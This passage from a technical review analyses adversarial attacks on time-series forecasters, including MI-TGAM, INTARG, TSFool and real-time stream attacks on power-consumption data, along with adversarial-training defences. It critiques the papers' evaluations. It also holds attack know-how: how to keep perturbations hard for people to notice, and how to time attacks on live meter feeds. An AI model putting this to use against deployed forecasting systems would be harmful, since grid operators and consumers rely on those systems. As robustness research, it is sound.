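The two groups disagree about visibility largely because they measure it differently. Pialla and colleagues measure roughness, which rises steeply with frequency, while Gu and colleagues count only low frequencies as visible. The table shows both measures for three perturbations, each with 96 values, ε = 0.1 and a Euclidean length of 0.98.

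| Perturbation | Roughness | Length of the low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.160 | 0.05 |
| Twelve values up, then twelve down, repeated | 0.006 | 0.92 |
| Every value up by 0.1 | 0 | 0.98 |

The two measures rank the perturbations in opposite orders. Roughness rates the sawtooth as the easiest to see and the constant shift as invisible, whereas low-frequency length rates the constant shift as the easiest to see.

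Each measure fits a different situation. A sawtooth stands out on a smooth curve even if the viewer has never seen the original. A constant shift is noticeable only to someone who knows the normal level, such as an engineer who expects a machine to idle at 50 degrees. Gu and colleagues describe abrupt level shifts as the visible part of a square wave, but the edges of those shifts consist largely of high frequencies, which their measure excludes.

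If viewers mainly notice roughness, an attack that relies on slow changes could be harder to see and transfer better between models. If they mainly notice shifts in level, the attacker has to give up some transfer to make the attack harder to see. A test with human viewers, with and without access to normal data, could show which of the two they mainly notice.

### What momentum and neighbourhood sums do to roughness

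None of these roughness, entropy or frequency measurements included MI-FGSM, TNAI-FGSM or MI-TGAM. Pialla and colleagues left momentum out of their benchmark because they expected it to produce the same patterns as FGSM and BIM.

Momentum could even make BIM's perturbations rougher, because it tends to make the changes larger without aligning neighbouring ones. If neighbouring changes are independent and average zero, a perturbation's expected roughness is six times its average squared change. This gives 6ε² for FGSM. In the earlier ten-iteration model, the expected roughness is about 1.4ε² for BIM and at least 3ε² for MI-FGSM.

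Averaging gradients over neighbouring time stamps should have the opposite effect. If the gradients at different time stamps are independent and normally distributed, their sign changes at every second time stamp on average. With TNAI-FGSM's overlapping averages of 13 gradients, the sign would change only about once in eight time stamps. A full step of ε along the signs of these averages has an expected roughness of about 1.3ε², compared with 6ε² for FGSM.

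MI-TGAM's sum over windows can also smooth the perturbation. For a forecaster that predicts one value as a weighted sum of its inputs, ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + w_Lx_L, the gradient at position l in a single window is 2(ŷ − y) · w_l, so weights with alternating signs produce a sawtooth. As the window moves along the series, each observation passes through every position, so its summed gradient combines all the weights, each multiplied by the error of a different window. If the errors change slowly from window to window, neighbouring observations have similar sums and usually receive changes in the same direction, but the sawtooth can return if the errors alternate in sign.

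So far, the only evidence that MI-TGAM's perturbations are smoother is a set of plots by Su and colleagues. For the rival attacks, they randomly chose one change per time stamp, which can itself create a sawtooth because neighbouring changes may come from unrelated windows. A numerical comparison would have to avoid this and should report low-frequency content as well as roughness. If two perturbations have the same Euclidean length, less high-frequency content means more low-frequency content, so a smoother MI-TGAM perturbation would be easier to see by Gu and colleagues' measure.

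## Live data, recurrent models and trained defences

MI-TGAM uses later readings to choose its change to a given reading. An attacker with a complete archive has those later readings, but one who intercepts a meter's signal on its way to a forecaster must choose each change before they exist.

### How much of the future the attacks need

The last window that contains time stamp t starts at t. With L = H = 96, its inputs run from t to t + 95 and its targets from t + 96 to t + 191. The sum over windows therefore needs L + H − 1 = 191 observations after t.

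More iterations reach further ahead. At the second iteration, the gradients for t depend on the changes already made to readings up to t + 95, and the change at t + 95 depended on 191 observations after that. After K iterations, the change at t depends on up to

K · (L − 1) + H

later observations.

| Attack on the reading at t | Later observations needed | On hourly data |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the window that ends at t | 96 | 4 days |
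| MI-TGAM, one iteration | 191 | 8 days |
| MI-TGAM, ten iterations | 1,046 | 44 days |

By then the forecaster has already used the reading. Su and colleagues point out that nobody can change a value once it is part of the historical record. Their constraint requires the change at each time stamp to be the same in every window, but it still lets the attacker use data that was not yet available at the time.

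They also describe TGSM, the one-step version, as working through the series in order and calculating one new change for each new observation. But the formula for that change sums over windows that are not yet complete. When the reading at t arrives, the only complete window containing it is the one that ends at t, so a live attacker has only one of the 96 terms, and the loss for that window still contains 96 unknown values. The degradation figures for MI-TGAM probably overstate what it could do on a live feed.

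### Replacing the truth with a forecast

One substitute for the unknown values is the model's own clean forecast, which *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* uses. With squared error, the loss becomes

J(δ) = (1/H) · [(ŷ₁(x + δ) − ŷ₁(x))² + … + (ŷ_H(x + δ) − ŷ_H(x))²]

This loss is zero at δ = 0 and is never lower, so its gradient there is zero. FGSM then changes nothing, BIM stays at the clean window, and MI-FGSM would have to divide zero by zero. Absolute error has the same problem because standard software sets its derivative to zero at this point. The attack needs a random start, as in PGD, or a different loss.

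An attacker can avoid the zero gradient in a classifier by using the predicted class as the label, since its probability is almost always below 1. The gradient is zero again at the clean series if the attacker compares whole sets of probabilities, as in the gradient method of Pialla and colleagues, which maximises the divergence between the original and altered outputs. They avoid this by starting from a random perturbation.

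A random start gives the attack a gradient, but the attacker still doesn't know whether the forecast is too high or too low. Suppose the clean forecast is 10 kW too high and the attacker can move it by 2 kW. An attacker who knows the true value moves it up, and the squared error rises from 100 to 144. An attacker who only wants to move it away from the clean forecast may move it up or down, which gives a squared error of 144 or 64. If both directions are equally likely, the average is 104, an increase of 4 instead of 44.

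An attacker can instead raise or lower the forecast itself, which has a usable gradient at the clean window. Someone who only wants a low forecast doesn't need the true value. ADJM, an alternative to MI-TGAM, works this way and uses a support vector machine to predict the more damaging direction for each window. In Su and colleagues' test with separate changes for each window, ADJM did more white-box damage to TimesNet than FGSM did with the true values. If they trained the support vector machine only on earlier data, then past data contains a good deal of information about the best direction.

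### Attacks designed for streams

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines an attacker who observes only past data and can change only future data. This attacker faces a trade-off, because waiting reveals more of the recording but leaves less of it to change.

Their attack learns by imitation. An "expert" algorithm first finds good perturbations for complete recordings. A recurrent network then learns to predict the expert's choices from the part of each recording that has already played. They tested the attack on a convolutional network that recognises ten spoken commands in one-second clips. The attacker could query this target freely and read its confidence scores. The attack added five bursts of noise to each clip, each lasting a hundredth of a second, and the recurrent network chose only when to play them.

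At the loudest setting, the real-time attack succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best expert. The attack's lack of access to the rest of the clip seems to explain little of this gap. Its bursts missed the expert's timing by 0.1135 seconds on average, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds after it had processed the whole clip. Most of the error arose because the network imperfectly imitated an expert whose own answers varied from run to run.

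Gong and colleagues used a gradient-free expert, but they note that a gradient attack could also serve as the expert, and they prefer deterministic experts. MI-TGAM is deterministic. An attacker could run it on archived data, where the future is known, and train a network to predict the changes MI-TGAM makes from earlier readings alone. It is not known how much of MI-TGAM's effect the network would retain.

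An attacker working on live data may also have a limited number of attacks, and want to use them on the most vulnerable inputs without knowing what will arrive next. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer must accept or reject each candidate on the spot.

### INTARG

INTARG, which Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues published in April 2026, combines this kind of selection with gradient-sign attacks. Its target is a convolutional network that forecasts the next value of a power series from a short window. The attacker has white-box access and a fixed-size buffer of recent data, and the procedure has four steps:

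1. Train the forecaster on three quarters of the initial buffer, and use the rest to calibrate an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability.
2. For each new reading, compute the width of the forecast's interval.
3. Compare it with a high quantile of recent widths, such as the 90th percentile for an attack rate of 10%.
4. If the width reaches the threshold, perturb the input with FGSM, BIM or NI-FGSM, the look-ahead version of MI-FGSM. Otherwise leave it alone.

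The tests used minute-by-minute consumption data, scaled to between 0 and 1, from one French household and 25 houses in the Pecan Street database in Texas. The table gives the root mean squared error on the attacked steps, first for INTARG and then for attacks at a similar rate that ignore the interval width.

| Data | Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | FGSM | 0.253 / 0.117 | 0.297 / 0.237 |
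| Household | BIM | 0.280 / 0.129 | 0.310 / 0.287 |
| Household | NI-FGSM | 0.295 / 0.262 | 0.393 / 0.348 |
| Pecan Street | FGSM | 0.230 / 0.098 | 0.257 / 0.161 |
| Pecan Street | BIM | 0.241 / 0.100 | 0.289 / 0.177 |
| Pecan Street | NI-FGSM | 0.242 / 0.104 | 0.290 / 0.179 |

The error under INTARG was up to 2.17 times the error under the baseline attack on the household data and up to 2.42 times on Pecan Street, with attacks on fewer than 10% of time steps. These ratios do not measure the increase over the clean error.

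Much of the difference may have existed before any attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but they also explain that intervals widen when demand is volatile. INTARG therefore attacks when the forecaster is least certain, often at peaks, where its errors are probably large anyway. The paper does not report the forecaster's error at the selected steps without the attack.

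The effect of the budget supports this reading. On Pecan Street, tripling FGSM's budget raised INTARG's error by 0.027 and the baseline's by 0.063. Extending a straight line through the results for budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 back to zero gives an error of about 0.22 for INTARG and 0.07 for the baseline. This rough estimate suggests that the error at the selected steps was already three times as large without an attack, and that the perturbations added less error there than elsewhere.

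Momentum gave mixed results. On Pecan Street, NI-FGSM was barely stronger than BIM, which would be expected if the gradients rarely changed sign. On the household data, it doubled the baseline's error at the smallest budget, from 0.129 to 0.262. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not report the step sizes or numbers of iterations, so part of this gain could come from larger changes.

To work on a stream, INTARG forecasts only one step and treats each window separately. Forecasting one step reduces the number of unknown future values from 96 to one, but the description omits what replaces that value in the loss. It also omits whether a perturbed reading stays perturbed in the next window. If the reading reverts to its original value, the attack has the inconsistency that MI-TGAM was designed to remove.

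### Gradients in recurrent networks

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *TSFool* that gradient attacks work poorly on recurrent classifiers because the network's cyclical computation "prevents direct model differentiation".

A recurrent network updates an internal state hₜ from the previous state and the current input, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Over a window of L values, this amounts to an ordinary network with L layers that share the same weights. Backpropagation through time applies the chain rule to those layers:

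∂J/∂xₜ = ∂J/∂h_L · ∂h_L/∂h_{L−1} · … · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

Developers normally train recurrent networks with this calculation, so an attacker with white-box access can use it too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unfolding the network makes it differentiable, but object that this is slow and scales badly to long series. One backward pass does take time proportional to the series length L, and its steps must run in order.

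Their own results show that gradient attacks work on these models. JSMA and DeepFool also use the model's derivatives. The table gives averages over ten UCR datasets, and the perturbation size is relative to the range of the data.

| Attack | Success (%) | Seconds per series | Perturbation size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12 | 0.0018 | 37.13 |
| PGD | 76.84 | 0.1327 | 22.71 |
| DeepFool | 81.58 | 0.0276 | 21.45 |
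| JSMA | 83.53 | 1.0287 | 15.06 |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 19.54 | not reported | 7.68 |
| TSFool | 87.76 | 0.0230 | 4.63 |

TSFool's success rate was only about four percentage points above JSMA's, and TSFool had the advantage of choosing which series to perturb, while the other attacks had to perturb the whole test set. It looks for series that the classifier gets wrong although they resemble their own class, then moves correctly classified neighbours towards them. TSFool's much smaller perturbations are a better argument for it than any failure of gradients.

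Gradient attacks also worked on recurrent models in other experiments. Mode and Hoque's attacks raised the errors of LSTM and GRU forecasters, and Koren and colleagues found a recurrent network easier to attack than a convolutional one. The recurrent SegRNN was about as vulnerable to MI-TGAM on ETT as the feed-forward FreTS, although SegRNN processes several readings per recurrent step and so needs fewer steps.

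The gradient can vanish over long chains. If each factor ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ shrinks the gradient by 10%, the first of 96 inputs has a gradient about 0.00005 times as large as the last. A sign attack still moves that first input by the full ε, which makes the perturbation easier to notice and adds almost nothing to the loss. If each factor keeps only 30% of the gradient, the first input's gradient falls below the smallest number that standard single-precision arithmetic can represent, so the computer rounds it to zero and the attack leaves that input unchanged. LSTM and GRU networks have gates that can keep these factors close to 1.

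Momentum cannot restore a gradient that has vanished, because it only adds up gradients for the same value. Summing over windows can help, because an early reading in one window is a late reading in another, but the sum then depends mostly on a few windows. If the gradient shrinks by 10% per step, the ten windows in which a reading is among the last ten inputs carry about 65% of the total weight. This helps a live attacker, because those ten windows need at most 105 later observations instead of 191.

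*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* likewise finds that the readings just before the forecast are the most vulnerable. It also points out that models such as Chronos sort input values into discrete bins. This hinders gradient attacks more than recurrence does, because a small change within a bin has no effect and the derivative is zero. Among the models it tested, larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to gradient attacks, but size had no consistent effect under black-box attacks.

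### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training minimises the loss under attack instead of the clean loss. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

average over training windows of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Each step of adversarial training runs an attack on the current model, then updates the weights using the perturbed windows, often mixed with clean ones. With ten-step BIM, this takes about eleven backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Unlike a live attacker, the defender knows the future values, because they are already in the training data.

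Making a forecaster more robust can reduce its accuracy on clean data. Suppose one forecaster repeats the latest reading, and another continues the latest trend with 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁. Their errors on clean data are 0.15 and 0.05. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.1 can move the first forecast by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, because the second has weights of 2 and −1. The worst errors are then 0.25 and 0.35, so adversarial training would favour the first forecaster, even though its clean error is three times as large.

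In principle, the same training also protects against momentum and neighbourhood attacks. An attacker who perturbs each window separately could also choose any temporally unified perturbation, so a model that withstands every perturbation within the budget also withstands MI-TGAM. But training covers only the perturbations that the chosen attack finds. A model trained on FGSM alone can develop misleading gradients at clean inputs and remain vulnerable to other perturbations, so testing it with FGSM again would overstate its robustness.

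### What researchers have tested

Pialla and colleagues used a simpler procedure in 2023. For each of the 128 UCR datasets, they attacked the training series with SGM, their smooth attack, and trained the classifier on the original and attacked series together. SGM's success rate fell on 122 datasets, reaching zero on 72 of them, and stayed the same on the other six.

These figures are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against other attacks. Pialla and colleagues suggest that it worked so well because SGM's series lie close to the originals, and they did not test the defended models against BIM. They also do not report accuracy on clean data, which matters because an attack would also have a success rate of zero against a classifier that assigned every series to the same class.

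Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, defended two LSTM forecasters against FGSM and BIM, using adversarial training and a method that hardens the network's weights layer by layer. One forecaster predicted a household's daily power consumption, and the other predicted how many more days a hard disk would last. The defences lowered the root mean squared error by 72.41% on the electricity data and by 94.81% on the hard-disk data.

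If those reductions are relative to the error under attack, the undefended models' errors were about 3.6 and 19 times the defended ones. These ratios depend as much on how badly the attack damaged the original model as on how good the defended one is, and they don't show how the defence affects error on clean data. The electricity model is also a poor test of temporal attacks because it used only the previous day's values. With a window length of one, its windows did not overlap and there were no neighbouring time steps to average over.

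Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied attacks that worsen the forecast of one series by changing a few others. They trained the forecaster together with a model that learns to create such attacks. They also adapted randomised smoothing, which combines a model's outputs for many noisy copies of the input. Both defences did better than their baselines.

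Luo and colleagues ran the closest test so far of a defence against these attacks in 2024. TNAI-FGSM still did more damage than BIM to their retrained aircraft detectors. On images, momentum also made BIM stronger against a model trained to resist attacks. Both results suggest that a defence tested only on FGSM and BIM will look somewhat stronger than it is.

Two defences from 2026, ARTA and the median-based method of Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, do more than add attacked examples to the training data once. The median-based method withstood an attack limited by dynamic time warping, which is a different threat from attacks that use momentum or sums over windows. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues cite a 2025 method for power-system data, designed with real-time limits in mind, that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations before classification.

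Su and colleagues' main tests use four standard forecasters with no trained defence, so their results do not show how well MI-TGAM would work against one. A useful test would attack a defended model with two sets of perturbations, one computed from its own gradients and one from those of an undefended surrogate. If the surrogate's perturbations did more damage, the defence would have made the model's gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model much more robust.
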